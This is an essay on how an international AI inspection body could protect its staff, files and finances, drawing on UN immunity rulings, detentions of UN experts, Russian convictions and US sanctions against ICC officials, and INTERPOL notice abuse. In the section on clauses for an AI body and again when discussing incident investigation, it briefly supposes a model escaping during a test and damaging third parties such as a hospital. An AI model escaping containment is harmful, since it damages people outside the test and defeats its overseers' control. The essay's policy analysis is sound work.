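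Param Cumaraswamy, a Malaysian lawyer, was the UN's special rapporteur on the independence of judges and lawyers. In 1995 he told a magazine he was concerned that business interests were influencing Malaysian courts. Companies and individuals sued him for defamation in four cases, seeking $112 million in total. Kofi Annan, then Secretary-General, confirmed that Cumaraswamy had spoken in his official capacity, but Malaysian judges wanted to decide at trial whether he had, which would have defeated much of the purpose of the immunity.

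In 1999 the court found by 14 votes to one that Cumaraswamy was immune. It held that national courts must decide a claim of immunity at the start of a case, and must give the Secretary-General's finding the greatest weight, setting it aside only for the most compelling reasons. It also held that Malaysia's government should have passed that finding on to its judges. The following year the High Court in Kuala Lumpur accepted his immunity and dismissed the first of the suits, nearly five years after the interview.

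The law on immunity against a person's own state is therefore fairly clear, and Malaysia eventually followed it. But an AI investigator in detention could not wait five years, and not every AI body could use this procedure. Only UN organs and agencies with the General Assembly's authorisation can request an advisory opinion, so the coalition that Chesterman and Hall propose would need another tribunal. Some states, including China, have also made reservations to the clause on disputes. Romania had made one too, but the court still answered the question about Mazilu because the UN had asked it under the Charter rather than under that clause. As a result, Romania had not promised to treat the answer as decisive.

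### When the police do not wait

Moncef Kartas, a Tunisian-German arms expert, investigated breaches of the arms embargo on Libya for a panel that reports to the UN Security Council. On 26 March 2019, armed men arrested him at Tunis airport. Tunisia accused him of espionage, partly because he owned a radio device for tracking aircraft. His side said that anyone could buy the device and that he used it to follow civil flights that might be breaking the embargo, according to the UN Working Group on Arbitrary Detention's *Opinion No. 26/2020 concerning Moncef Kartas (Tunisia)* (2020). When he tried to call the UN, one of the men took his phone. An interrogator later told him that his immunity did not apply in Tunisia, or that the interrogator "did not care" about it.

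In *Germany weighs in on immunity of German-Tunisian UN arms expert*, Reiter and Talmon (2020) set out and reject Tunisia's three reasons for denying the UN arms expert immunity. Tunisia said he had entered privately on his Tunisian passport, his mission concerned Libya rather than Tunisia, and the charges had nothing to do with his UN work. Reiter and Talmon answer that neither the passport nor the subject of the mission affects an expert's immunity, and that Tunisia had made no reservation about its own citizens. The third argument is more serious, because no treaty protects an expert who spies outside his UN work. But the convention leaves the decision on waiving immunity to the Secretary-General, and Tunisia never asked for a waiver. The UN studied the Tunisian file, found it unconvincing and called for the charges to be dropped. Tunisia rejected the claim of immunity the next day, according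 to Naharnet's *Tunisia Rejects U.N. Immunity Claim for Arms Expert*.

A Tunis court released Kartas on bail after eight weeks, on the day the Security Council was due to discuss his detention. He had unusually good support, because Germany chaired the Council committee that oversaw his panel and he was a German citizen. Tunisia did not let a German consul see him for six weeks, because he was also a Tunisian citizen. Despite Germany's support, the case was still open when he left the panel in February 2020, and Tunisia still had not returned his laptop, phone and documents.

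His side also told the UN Working Group on Arbitrary Detention that the arrest, three weeks before his panel's interim report, kept his final conclusions out of that report and stopped the panel from travelling to Tunisia for several months. If so, Tunisia disrupted the investigation even though it had the weaker legal case. An AI investigator could be treated the same way, since her laptop would hold software for breaking into computers, which looks more suspicious than a flight tracker.

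The IAEA had a milder dispute with Iran that October. Guards at the Natanz enrichment plant stopped an inspector after she set off a detector alarm at the entrance. Iran said it had found traces of explosive nitrates, and cancelled her accreditation. The agency rejected this account and told its board that Iran had temporarily prevented her from leaving the country, which it called unacceptable. Under the standard nuclear inspection agreement, a state may object to an individual inspector at any time, and the agency must then propose another. Iran could therefore remove her from the job without violating her immunity, though that right did not cover keeping her in the country. Her case suggests that immunity is better at protecting an inspector's liberty than at ensuring she can carry out the inspection.

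In Yemen, the Houthis, an armed movement that controls the capital, do not accept the law at all. Arab News' *Security Council condemns death of UN rights worker in Houthi jail* reports that they detained dozens of UN and aid workers in June 2024 and accused them of belonging to an "American-Israeli spy network", which the UN denies. On 2 December 2026 the UN's envoy said 70 UN staff and five former staff were in detention, according to UA.News' *UN envoy says Yemen war has entered dangerous escalation*. In June, the figure for current staff was 73.

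Two of the detainees have died in custody. The second was Mohammed al-Shami, who worked for the UN's human rights office. The UN announced his death on 31 October and said he had died more than a month earlier, but Arab News' *How Houthi detentions are choking Yemen’s humanitarian lifeline* reported that he had been dead for a year and a half. The New Arab's *UN accused of failing to protect Yemeni staff* reported that the UN had received no proof during his detention that he was alive. The article also relays criticism that the UN treats local employees differently from foreign ones.

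The law gives Yemeni staff the same immunity for their official acts as foreign staff, as a UN spokesman repeated in June, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for release of personnel detained by Houthis in Yemen* (2026). The UN has appealed to the Security Council and to governments with influence over the Houthis. "Unfortunately, we haven't received the results we needed," its deputy spokesman said in November, according to Yeni Şafak's *UN condemns broadcast of coerced statement* (2026).

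Most large AI data centres are in countries with working courts and foreign ministries that care about their reputation, so Kartas's case is probably a better guide for an AI body than Yemen. Yemen is more relevant to hiring decisions, because local employees cannot fly home when relations deteriorate and their families live within reach of people who might threaten them.

### The investigator's position

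Now suppose that the investigator's organisation has an immunities agreement copied from the IAEA's, and that States A, B and C have joined it. She is an ordinary member of staff and a citizen of State A, which wants to prosecute her.

| Where she is | Can she be tried for official acts? | Can police detain her? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| State B, the host | No | Not while she is on inspection duty; otherwise it depends on the headquarters agreement | Her private acts have no protection |
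| State A, her own | No, unless A has made a reservation about its citizens | Not on inspection duty or travelling for it; possibly on a family visit | A can claim that the test was a private act |
| State C, a member she inspects | No | Not during the inspection or the journeys to and from it | C can refuse to accept her as an inspector |
| State D, if it has not joined | Yes, unless D's own law prevents it | Yes | D has promised the body nothing |
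| A member state, after she leaves the job | No, for what she did officially | Yes, if police suspect her of something else | She needs her former employer to confirm that the act was official |

If D had joined, the connecting flight would be part of her official journey and the airport police should not detain her. If they did, the body would confirm that the test was official, and under the reasoning in the Cumaraswamy opinion a court in D should consider that first. The arguments about dual criminality and persecution might never arise. But A would probably copy Tunisia and claim that she went beyond her task when she tested the model without the company's permission. The outcome would then depend on how clearly her instructions authorised the test.

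If D had not joined, a UN body could still rely on the UN Charter, which obliges every member to grant UN officials the immunities they need for their work. This is a reason to place an AI body within the UN, even for people who would prefer a smaller, faster coalition.

States that join an immunity agreement can still weaken its protection through reservations. The IAEA agreement expressly permits them, and Reiter and Talmon note that some states have used reservations to limit the protection the 1946 Convention gives their own citizens serving as UN experts. An AI agreement that also permits reservations could leave American and Chinese engineers less protected at home, and the body would most need to recruit from those two countries.

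Contractors are in an even weaker position. An AI body would probably hire security firms and evaluators such as METR. The Mazilu opinion gives them some protection, because the court looked at whether the UN had given someone a mission, not at the person's administrative status. An individual evaluator with a letter of appointment could therefore qualify as an expert on mission, but her firm and the colleague who maintains its servers would not. A prosecutor who could not charge the evaluator might search the firm's office instead.

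Former staff appear better protected in law than in practice. Under both the UN and IAEA texts, experts keep their immunity for official acts after the mission ends, and the same principle generally applies to officials. But their special protection from arrest ends when they leave, and they can no longer show a valid pass or count on a duty officer to answer the phone.

### Laptops, logs and the cloud

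The 1946 Convention makes the UN's archives, and all documents it owns or holds, inviolable "wherever located". The UN may also communicate in code, which gives its staff a good basis for refusing to decrypt their messages. The IAEA's agreement has the same rules. In State D, these protections would cover the interview notes on the investigator's laptop if D was a party to them and its police checked the law before copying the disk.

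Electronic evidence does not fit these rules perfectly. An investigator's notes on her own phone may belong to the body, but the phone does not. If the body rents storage from an American cloud company, the files are probably still part of its archives. But the company would receive any court order or secret preservation order, and it may not know whose files they are or may not be allowed to tell the body. The body could reduce the risk by encrypting everything before upload and keeping the keys at headquarters.

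Inviolability also does not extend to the originals of copied files. When an AI company gives the body a copy of its logs, the authorities may not seize that copy, but they can still demand the company's own and ask its engineers what they told the investigator. Seized correspondence can endanger people even when its content is innocent, if their captors already believe they are spies. Maysaa Shuja'aldeen, an analyst at the Sanaa Center for Strategic Studies, told Arab News that the Houthis sometimes find completely ordinary emails when they go through aid workers' laptops.

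### Clauses for an AI body

The two most detailed published drafts of an AI treaty would send inspectors into data centres but contain no immunity clause for inspectors, staff or files. One is MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025). The other is an earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of If Anyone Builds It, a book that shares MIRI's concerns. Both leave many details to annexes, which is where the Chemical Weapons Convention put its inspectors' immunities, but neither lists immunity as a matter for an annex.

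Both do protect whistleblowers. States may not retaliate against people who report violations in good faith, including by prosecuting them or restricting their movement. Whistleblowers are defined to include public officials and anyone else with material information, so an inspector who exposed a secret training run might be protected. The protection would not cover an inspector who had found nothing wrong or one whose test had gone badly.

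The draft by Scher and colleagues requires inspectors representing the United States and China to approve larger training runs in person. If the drafters later copied the UN's immunity rules, these inspectors might count as delegates, who have no protection against the government that sent them. The earlier draft assigns inspections to an international agency's own officials, who would fit the existing rules for inspectors much better.

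The lack of protection in transit is the easiest gap to close, because the Chemical Weapons Convention already provides a model. Member states of an AI body would have to protect inspectors from the moment they leave home until they return, including on unplanned stopovers. The body's founding treaty should also require police to contact the body before acting on a foreign arrest request, and to inform it within hours of detaining an inspector. It should ban reservations that let a state deny these protections to its own citizens.

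The body could give every member a list of the individuals and firms it has hired as contractors. People on the list would have the same immunity as staff for work done on the body's instructions, and the firms' records of that work would count as the body's archives. Governments will reasonably worry that a rival's intelligence officers could get in under a consulting contract, so they could have a fixed period to object to a name. After that period, they could not remove the person from an inspection that had already begun.

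A clause on evidence should define archives to include data, encryption keys and test results on any device or server, whoever owns it. Members would agree not to order a cloud provider to preserve, copy or disclose this material without the body's consent, and not to force inspectors to unlock their devices. AI companies may object that an inspector could then carry out their model weights on a laptop that nobody is allowed to search. Scher and colleagues avoid this by forbidding inspectors to remove storage devices or data from a training site, but that leaves the evidence with the party under inspection. As a compromise, weights could stay on site while inspectors take away their notes, measurements and a sealed record of what they tested, which would make any later change to the originals detectable.

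Testing needs a new clause, since nuclear and chemical inspectors do not run software that might attack a third party. It could read: "Members shall treat as official and authorised any act that an inspector carries out in good faith under a test plan approved by the head of the body, including effects that the plan did not intend." The word "authorised" is meant to protect inspectors from the charge of accessing a computer "without right". The mention of unintended effects covers a model that escapes during a test. An inspector who ignored the plan, or knew that the containment was faulty, would not be acting in good faith, and the head of the body could waive her immunity.

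Such a clause would be unfair to a company whose systems the escaped model had damaged, unless the company could claim compensation from someone. The 1946 Convention requires the UN to provide a way to settle disputes involving officials with immunity. An AI body would need a claims procedure and enough money or insurance to pay for the damage from a serious intrusion, and governments would probably insist on both before agreeing to protect the person who ran the test.

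## What happens when a state prosecutes or sanctions officials anyway?

An immunity clause binds only the states that accept it, and the states most likely to attack an international body may never join. The International Criminal Court (ICC), which opened in The Hague in 2002, tries people for genocide, war crimes, crimes against humanity and aggression when national courts cannot or will not. It has 125 member states, but Russia and the United States are not among them, and both have attacked it. Russia has sentenced nine current and former ICC officials to prison. The United States has imposed sanctions on half of the court's judges and, since October 2026, on the whole institution. The American campaign has done far more damage, mainly because the ICC depended on American companies and on banks that fear American law.

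### Russia's convictions

In March 2023 the ICC issued arrest warrants for President Vladimir Putin and his commissioner for children's rights, Maria Lvova-Belova, over the alleged deportation of Ukrainian children. Russian investigators responded by opening cases against the ICC's prosecutor, Karim Khan, and several judges. The interior ministry put Khan on its wanted list in May, the Italian judge Rosario Salvatore Aitala in June and the Japanese judge Tomoko Akane in July, according to Postimees' *Venemaa kandis Rahvusvahelise Kriminaalkohtu kohtuniku tagaotsitavate nimekirja*. Akane's entry did not state what crime she was accused of.

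On 12 December 2025 the Moscow City Court convicted Khan and eight current and former ICC judges in their absence. It found them guilty of prosecuting innocent people, illegal detention and attempted violence against people under international protection, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Jails ICC Judges, Prosecutor in Absentia Over Putin Arrest Warrant* (2025). Khan received 15 years, to be served if a country surrenders him, and the judges received between three and a half and 15 years. UN human-rights experts called the convictions a "flagrant violation of international law" because the ICC's founding treaty, the Rome Statute, gives its judges and prosecutors immunity for official acts, according to JURIST's *UN experts denounce Russia conviction of ICC prosecutor*. Russia replies that it never joined the treaty.

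On 8 October 2026 Russia's Prosecutor General announced that he had asked other countries to detain and extradite all nine. Reports differ on which countries received which requests. UNN's *Moscow is seeking the extradition of the ICC president* describes a request to the Netherlands for all nine, and others to countries Russia did not name. Jiji Press's *Russia Demands Handover of ICC President Akane* reports that Russia asked the Netherlands for Akane and "relevant countries" for the other eight. The Russian announcement named the wrong person as the ICC's president, a post Akane had held since March 2024.

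A Dutch justice ministry spokesperson told the Japanese broadcaster NHK that extraditions to Russia had essentially stopped in 2021 and that the Netherlands firmly supported the ICC's judges and staff, according to An ninh Thủ đô's *Nga yêu cầu bắt giữ và dẫn độ 9 quan chức*. Japan called Russia's extradition requests "unjustified and unacceptable" and promised further protests to Moscow, according to News' *Russia seeks extradition of 9 ICC officials convicted in absentia* (2026). The halt in Dutch extraditions protects Akane, but it would also protect anyone else Russia wanted. A host state that still extradited people to the prosecuting country would have to decide whether the official was immune.

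The Russian cases have not visibly changed the ICC's decisions. In June 2024, when at least three ICC officials were already on Russia's wanted list, the court issued warrants for the country's former defence minister, Sergei Shoigu, and its most senior general, Valery Gerasimov. The warrant for Putin still stands. The cases affect the nine officials mainly when they travel, because they risk arrest in any country willing to help Russia, even after they leave office. Some of those countries are ICC members. Tajikistan twice received Putin without arresting him, and on 20 November 2026 it gave notice that it was leaving the court, according to Human Rights Watch's *ICC* (2026).

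### American sanctions

The United States first sanctioned ICC officials in 2020. After the ICC authorised an investigation of alleged war crimes in Afghanistan, including by American troops, President Donald Trump issued an order allowing his government to freeze officials' assets. In September it sanctioned the prosecutor at the time, Fatou Bensouda, and one of her senior colleagues. Joe Biden's administration lifted the sanctions in April 2021. Five months later Khan, who had succeeded Bensouda, announced that he would concentrate on the Taliban and Islamic State and give the alleged American crimes lower priority. This gave the United States most of what it had wanted from the sanctions, but they had already ended and Khan cited limited resources, so nobody can show that they caused his decision.

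Trump signed a broader order on 6 February 2025 that protects Americans and citizens of allies such as Israel that have not accepted the ICC's jurisdiction. By then the ICC had issued a warrant for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, over the war in Gaza. National Law Review's *U.S. Sanctions the International Criminal Court Itself* describes most of the stages in which the sanctions list grew.

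| Date | Whom the United States listed |
|---|---|
| February 2025 | Prosecutor Karim Khan |
| 5 June 2025 | Four judges, two involved in the Netanyahu warrant and two in the Afghanistan investigation |
| 20 August 2025 | Two more judges and both deputy prosecutors |
| 4 September 2025 | Palestinian human-rights organisations |
| 18 December 2025 | Two more judges |
| August 2026 | President Tomoko Akane and a senior trial lawyer, Abdoulaye Seye |
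| 9 October 2026 | The ICC itself |

The US government has also listed a UN human-rights expert on the Palestinian territories. A listing freezes any property the person has in the United States and forbids Americans to give them money, goods or services. Foreign companies can face liability for routing a payment involving a listed person through an American bank, and the government can list them too if they give that person material support.

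Khan's banks closed his accounts. Kimberly Prost, a Canadian judge, lost her credit cards, Amazon's voice assistant stopped responding to her, and an e-book she had bought disappeared from her device, according to The Independent's *Cut off by their banks and even iced out by Alexa*. The banks that cancelled her cards had issued them in the Netherlands and Canada. Sanctions also bar the officials' families from the United States, and the Peruvian judge Luz del Carmen Ibáñez Carranza said her daughters could no longer attend work conferences there. According to Cybernews' *US sanctions on the ICC strengthen the case for European tech sovereignty*, The Independent reported that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's official email address, but Microsoft denied it.

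Organisations that were not on the sanctions list also pulled back. The Independent's *What to know about the International Criminal Court* (2025) reported that two American human-rights groups pulled out of events at the ICC's 2025 annual meeting for fear of breaking the sanctions, and that a Paris-based federation kept its American staff out of any meeting a listed official attended. A project to give victims medical care fell more than a year behind when a partner organisation left because of the sanctions, according to Infokava's *ICC under US sanctions*. Member states moved the 2026 meeting from New York to The Hague because listed officials and some delegations might not have been able to enter the United States. Akane had to brief the UN General Assembly by video.

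The October 2026 listing extended the ban to the ICC itself, but the Treasury issued licences that postponed much of the effect. The broadest one permits salaries, rent, members' contributions and routine services until 7 April 2027. The State Department has said it may adjust that period depending on whether the ICC's members make "meaningful progress" on American concerns, so the expiry date is in effect a deadline for negotiations.

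The ICC's judicial work has continued. The trial of the former Philippine president Rodrigo Duterte, the biggest case in the court's history, opened on 30 November 2026, and the warrant for Netanyahu remains in force. Prost says the listed officials are "absolutely undeterred", but judges would be expected to say this, so the open warrants and the Duterte trial are better evidence. The Associated Press reported that the sanctions had hampered many investigations. However, the ICC was also going through a leadership crisis over misconduct allegations against Khan, whom its members removed in July 2026, so it is hard to tell how much of any delay the sanctions caused.

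The United States has not got what it wanted by pressing the judges, but its pressure may have more effect on the member states, which could narrow the ICC's powers. Seven countries decided to leave in the year before the 2026 meeting, though Human Rights Watch cautions that American pressure does not explain all of the withdrawals. Diplomats have discussed exempting soldiers on international missions and clarifying when the ICC may prosecute sitting leaders of non-member states, according to the Reuters report *International Criminal Court meets under cloud of US sanctions* (2026). An ninh Thủ đô's *Hà Lan* reported that in early December the Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, said a group of members due to form on 7 December would begin talks with Washington about their ideas for addressing its concerns. By one estimate, an amendment to the Rome Statute could not come to a vote before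 December 2027, eight months after the main licence expires.

### Iran and the nuclear inspectors

Iran had a simpler option, because inspectors need to enter the country. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board declared that Iran had breached its nuclear safeguards obligations. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined nine days later. Iranian officials accused the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, of preparing the way for the attack with a biased report. Some called for his prosecution, and the hard-line newspaper *Kayhan* wrote that he should be tried and executed as an Israeli spy if he came to Iran. Britain, France and Germany condemned the threats, while Iran's ambassador to the UN denied that inspectors were in any danger.

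Iran's parliament passed a law suspending cooperation with the agency on 25 June, and President Masoud Pezeshkian put it into effect on 2 July. Any inspection then needed approval from the Supreme National Security Council. The inspectors had stayed in Tehran throughout the twelve-day war, but the last of them flew back to Vienna on 4 July.

Grossi kept his job and continued to report on Iran, but his agency could no longer verify what had happened to about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, close to weapons grade. Inspectors returned in late August to watch the refuelling of the Bushehr power plant and later visited other undamaged sites, but not the bombed enrichment plants. In September, Grossi and Iran's foreign minister agreed in Cairo on terms for new inspections. In November, the agency's board demanded information about the uranium stockpile, and Iran declared the Cairo agreement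 void.

Some of this would have happened without the threats or the law, since nobody can safely count uranium in a building under bombardment. That danger continued in 2026, when American forces struck Iran's Qeshm Island in early November, according to a headline carried by Africanews' *ICC president hits back at Trump administration penalties* (2026). But comparing Iran with Russia suggests that a state can hurt an inspectorate more by denying it access than by prosecuting its staff. Russia's convictions did not deprive the ICC of its Ukrainian evidence, because Ukraine was willing to supply it, whereas the evidence the IAEA needed was in Iran.

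An AI verification body could face a harder version of Iran's accusation. If it reported that a state was secretly training a banned model, a rival might use the report to justify attacking the data centre. The accused state would then have a serious reason to expel the inspectors, even if their report was accurate.

### How well the defences have worked

The Rome Statute makes it a crime to intimidate an ICC official or retaliate against one for doing their duty, with a maximum sentence of five years. Member states must also extend their own laws on obstructing justice to cover such acts when they happen on their territory or when their citizens commit them. The ICC has used the same article of the statute to convict people, including the Congolese politician Jean-Pierre Bemba in 2016, of corrupting witnesses. Using it against an American secretary of state or a Moscow judge would be much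 harder, because the ICC has no police, the suspects would stay in their own countries, and the court's judges would be ruling on an attack on themselves and their colleagues. The offence may deter a bank manager or an official in a member state, but it has not stopped governments from sanctioning ICC officials.

The Netherlands, as the ICC's host state, has been useful against Russia. It will not hand over the officials, and it provided a venue when New York became impractical. It can do much less about US sanctions, because it cannot easily force a private bank to risk its American business for one customer. The Dutch foreign minister defends the ICC but also argues that the court's members should discuss Washington's complaints. Any Dutch foreign minister has to consider the country's other interests in the United States, and an AI body's host would have to consider its own.

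The ICC has made the most progress in changing its suppliers. In 2025 its managers told staff that over 90% of its processes relied on American IT systems, especially Microsoft's, according to a Financial Times report relayed by the Russian state outlet Sputnik in *ICC Seeks to Replace US IT Providers Amid Sanctions Threat* (2025). Employees began downloading and printing documents in case they lost access. A year later, the ICC had moved its office software to openDesk, an open-source German product, and found alternative arrangements for health insurance and banking. In September 2026, The Straits Times' *ICC deputy prosecutor says court insulated against US sanctions* reported that the deputy prosecutor, Nazhat Shameem Khan, said the court was now "buffered" against sanctions.

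But two months later, banking was still the ICC's most pressing problem, according to Infokava. A court also needs forensic software and cloud storage for evidence, and IO+'s *New U.S. sanctions against the ICC threaten European sovereignty* (2026) identifies both as weak points. The ICC has stopped using dollars and American banks, but only a few banks will process its payments without any link to the United States, its registrar, Osvaldo Zavala Giler, said in remarks reported by UNN's *The ICC called on the European Commission to urgently determine its position*.

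Advance payments have given the ICC some time. It has paid staff months ahead since 2025, so a frozen account would not immediately leave them without income. Japan, its largest contributor, agreed to pay its 2027 share early, which covers nearly two months of spending, according to UA.News' *ICC President Akane to urge states to support court after US sanctions*. But these payments only help if the ICC restores normal banking before the money runs out. They also require advance warning, which the ICC had but a new AI body might not.

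The European Union has a law for this situation but has not used it. Its blocking statute dates from 1996, when American sanctions on Cuba, Iran and Libya threatened European firms. It forbids EU companies to comply with the foreign sanctions on its list and lets people harmed by those sanctions claim damages. The European Commission could add the ICC sanctions without a vote in favour from the Council or Parliament, according to Social Europe's *Europe Already Has a Weapon to Shield the ICC From Trump*. Berendsen called this a "nuclear option", though the Netherlands asked Brussels to prepare it, according to Voice of Vienna's *Europe Moves to Protect ICC From US Measures*. On 4 December 2026 the EU's justice commissioner, Michael McGrath, still would not say whether the Commission would activate it. He said there was an opportunity for dialogue and pointed to a recent notice that European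 suppliers should continue serving the ICC, according to News' *EU Comission prepares for all scenarios to protect ICC amid US sanctions* (2026).

Besides diplomacy, the statute's record is a reason to wait. The EU updated it in 2018 to protect trade with Iran, but large European companies left Iran anyway because they had more to lose in the United States. In 2021 the EU's highest court ruled on a dispute between Iran's Bank Melli and Telekom Deutschland, which had cancelled the bank's phone contracts. It held that a company may have to prove that it did not cancel because of American sanctions, but that national courts must also consider how much the company would lose by continuing. A bank facing an American fine in the billions could argue strongly that it would lose too much.

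Social Europe argues that this time is different, because a firm supplying the ICC with meals or electricity has little business to lose in America. This is probably true of caterers but not of banks, so the statute might keep the court supplied without ensuring that its staff are paid. Amnesty International and the International Federation for Human Rights have proposed an account at the European Central Bank, whose own statute allows it to deal with international organisations, according to Common Dreams' *Human Rights Groups Demand EU Protect ICC From ‘Financial Strangulation’ by Trump*. Diplomats were discussing the idea and wanted a banking solution by mid-February. It looks more promising than ordering commercial banks to keep serving the court, since a central bank would be much harder for Washington to threaten.

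American courts offer another, narrower defence. Human Rights Watch counts seven lawsuits over the sanctions, including its own. In July 2025 a federal judge in Maine stopped the government from enforcing the order against two American human-rights advocates, finding that it probably violated their freedom of speech. Such rulings may let Americans advise an international body, but they do not require a bank to serve it.

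### Did the ICC exceed its powers?

The American government argues that it is defending itself against the ICC, a court it never agreed to obey. It wants the court's powers to apply only to citizens of member states. Secretary of State Marco Rubio has called the ICC "a fatally politicized supranational court", and Russia and Israel also deny that it has jurisdiction over them. The complaint has some merit, because treaties normally bind only the states that consent to them.

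The ICC replies that it has jurisdiction over crimes committed on its members' territory, whoever commits them. France can try an American for a killing in Paris without US consent, and it can also give that power to an international court. By this reasoning, Afghanistan's membership covers acts by American soldiers there, and Ukraine's acceptance of the court's jurisdiction covers acts by Russians in Ukraine.

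The reply is convincing for ordinary suspects but less so for sitting heads of state. A French court normally could not try a serving foreign president, so it is less obvious that France can give the ICC the power to do so. The ICC's appeals judges decided in 2019 that such leaders have no immunity before the court, but some international lawyers still disagree. Palestine's status as a member state is also disputed. Even if the United States were right on both points, its response would go far beyond the alleged wrong, because sanctions on the whole institution also obstruct the cases from Uganda and the Philippines, in which no American or Israeli is on trial.

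A verification body that inspected only its own members would mostly avoid this objection, but an incident-investigation body would not. Suppose an American model escaped during a test and shut down a hospital in Kenya. If Kenya was a member and the United States was not, Kenya could invite investigators to examine the hospital's computers, just as it could send its own police. The logs needed to explain the incident might still be in California, and the US government could see a finding against the American company as jurisdiction without consent. The founding treaty should therefore distinguish between examining the damage in a member state, which needs no one else's permission, and demanding records from a non-member, which the body would have no right to do.

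Winning the legal argument might not be enough. According to Human Rights Watch, in 2026 the leaders of China, Russia and the United States adopted a declaration that expressed concern for state consent and said the ICC and similar bodies should not "abuse their jurisdiction". China and the United States also have most of the computing power that an AI body would want to inspect.

### What an AI body would depend on

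An AI body would need banks, email and cloud storage, as the ICC does. Amazon, Google and Microsoft control about 70% of Europe's cloud market, according to Cybernews, but the risk of a sudden shutdown may be smaller than this figure suggests, because one of the October licences allows American companies to keep providing the ICC with email, data storage, cybersecurity and ordinary business software. Peter Harrell, a sanctions specialist at Georgetown University, thinks the licence is meant to avoid driving Europeans towards their own technology. It has no expiry date, but Washington could still withdraw it, and it does not cover services to individually sanctioned officials.

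The licence also does not authorise exports that American law already controls. The United States controls exports of the most advanced AI chips, so an AI body under a similar licence might keep its payroll software but be unable to buy processors for its tests. Machines it already owned would keep running, although it could lose technical support and spare parts. An AI body therefore has good reason to buy some of its computing equipment instead of renting all of it, despite the cost.

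Losing access to models would do more harm than losing software. The ICC could replace Microsoft Office with openDesk, but inspectors cannot examine a secret American model without the cooperation of the company that holds it. If the United States listed the body, an American laboratory that let its inspectors test a model would be providing a service to a sanctioned organisation. Companies that wanted to cooperate would have to stop or ask the Treasury for permission, and a company that wanted to avoid inspection would have a strong legal excuse to refuse.

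Sanctions would also make it harder for the body to hire. An American evaluator such as METR could not work for a listed body without a licence. Engineers from other countries might refuse to join for fear of a US entry ban, since many of the best jobs in their field are in California. A judge near the end of a career can accept being barred from the United States more easily than a thirty-year-old engineer.

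Using European suppliers would reduce these risks but not remove them. In August 2026 the US government listed Autistici/Inventati, an Italian web-hosting collective, as a terrorist organisation, although Italy does not consider it one. According to Cybernews, the collective lost its PayPal account, its internet domain and its account at an Italian bank, and announced within days that it was closing. A small European company hosting an AI body's evidence could shut down just as quickly. The body should therefore keep encrypted copies of its evidence with at least two unrelated providers, and practise switching between them.

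The founding states could arrange other protection in advance. The host could guarantee the body an account at a central bank, and the EU could decide that its blocking statute will apply automatically if anyone sanctions the body, so that the Commission does not have to decide during a crisis. If the United States joined, the treaty should forbid members from sanctioning the body, its staff or its suppliers. Congress would need to write that ban into American law, because the order against the ICC rests on emergency powers that a president can use without asking Congress first.

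## Can a state use the body to pursue its own opponents?

Russia also tried to use INTERPOL against the ICC. Disclose's *How Moscow tracks down its opponents thanks to Interpol*, an investigation based on leaked files, reports that INTERPOL blocked 14 Russian requests between January and April 2024, seven of them aimed at the court's judges and its prosecutor. The safeguards worked in those cases, but the targets were well known and the motive was obvious. A state can much more easily present an unknown journalist or engineer as an ordinary criminal.

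### How INTERPOL circulates a name

INTERPOL connects the police of 196 countries but does not arrest anyone itself. Each country runs a National Central Bureau as its liaison office. A bureau that wants a Red Notice needs an arrest warrant or court order from its own country. It sends the request to INTERPOL's General Secretariat in Lyon, where the Notices and Diffusions Task Force, a team of lawyers and police officers, reviews it. If the task force approves, the Secretariat publishes the notice to every member. No country has to act on it, but many treat it as a valid request for a provisional arrest, according to an INTERPOL fact sheet (2025).

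A bureau can also send a diffusion, which goes directly to the countries it chooses. According to INTERPOL's *Compliance and review*, police receive a wanted-person diffusion by email, marked as still under review, before the task force has finished checking it. If the task force later refuses the diffusion, INTERPOL asks the recipients to update their databases, but by then they may have made an arrest.

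Bureaus can also write to each other through INTERPOL's secure messaging system. EJIL: Talk!'s *The Channel INTERPOL Has Chosen Not to Watch* (2026) gives the volume of traffic in each channel, counting notices and diffusions of all types.

| Channel | Who receives it | When INTERPOL reviews it | Volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | All member countries | Before publication, for Red Notices | 27,525 in 2025 |
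| Diffusion | Countries the sender chooses | After police receive the email, for wanted persons | 30,015 in 2025 |
| Direct message | Countries the sender chooses | Usually never | Tens of millions a year |

### What Article 3 forbids

Article 3 of INTERPOL's constitution forbids the organisation to undertake "any intervention or activities of a political, military, religious or racial character". Article 2 also requires it to work in the spirit of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. INTERPOL's *Repository of Practice* (2024) shows how its lawyers apply these rules.

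INTERPOL normally refuses to help with offences that are political by nature, such as treason and espionage. Many other cases mix political and ordinary elements. Since 1951, INTERPOL has applied a "predominance" test to these cases, refusing a request if the political side outweighs the ordinary crime. Its lawyers consider the alleged offence, the person's status, the country making the request, the views of other countries, obligations under international law, the effect on INTERPOL's neutrality, and the general context.

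INTERPOL's decision to cooperate depends on the facts of the case, not just the name of the charge. It would usually cooperate if a government accused someone of "undermining State security" and the case concerned a bombing that killed civilians at a religious site. It would usually refuse if the charge were "causing mass riots" and the suspect led an opposition group that protested after a disputed election.

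Some requests are hard to classify even when everyone knows the context. In October 2026 Britain reportedly asked INTERPOL to reject any Argentine requests for the arrest of people involved in an oil project off the Falkland Islands (Sanguinetti, 2026, *Argentina seeks INTERPOL action linked to Falklands Sea Lion project*). Drilling without a licence is an ordinary offence in most countries, but which country's licence is valid in those waters depends on who owns the islands.

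The biggest weakness is that INTERPOL does not weigh evidence or decide whether a suspect is guilty. Its staff can notice that an embezzlement charge is vague or suspiciously timed, but they do not establish whether any money is missing. As with extradition, a government is therefore most likely to succeed if it accuses its opponent of an ordinary crime.

### The review commission

People who think INTERPOL holds a file on them can apply to the Commission for the Control of INTERPOL's Files. INTERPOL's member states elect the commission's seven members. The commission first asks the Secretariat whether a file exists, then asks the bureau that supplied the data to justify it. Either side can ask for information to be kept from the other, though bureaus do this far more often. If the commission finds that the file breaks INTERPOL's rules, it can order the file deleted, and INTERPOL must comply.

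The commission has nine months to decide a deletion request, with extensions where necessary. It can order temporary measures in the meantime, such as blocking the data. But it cannot rule on whether the applicant or the police are telling the truth, as its leaders explained to INTERPOL's members (McHenry and Kamara (2025), in *Speech by CCF Chairperson Teresa McHenry and Vice-Chairperson Mohamed Kamara*).

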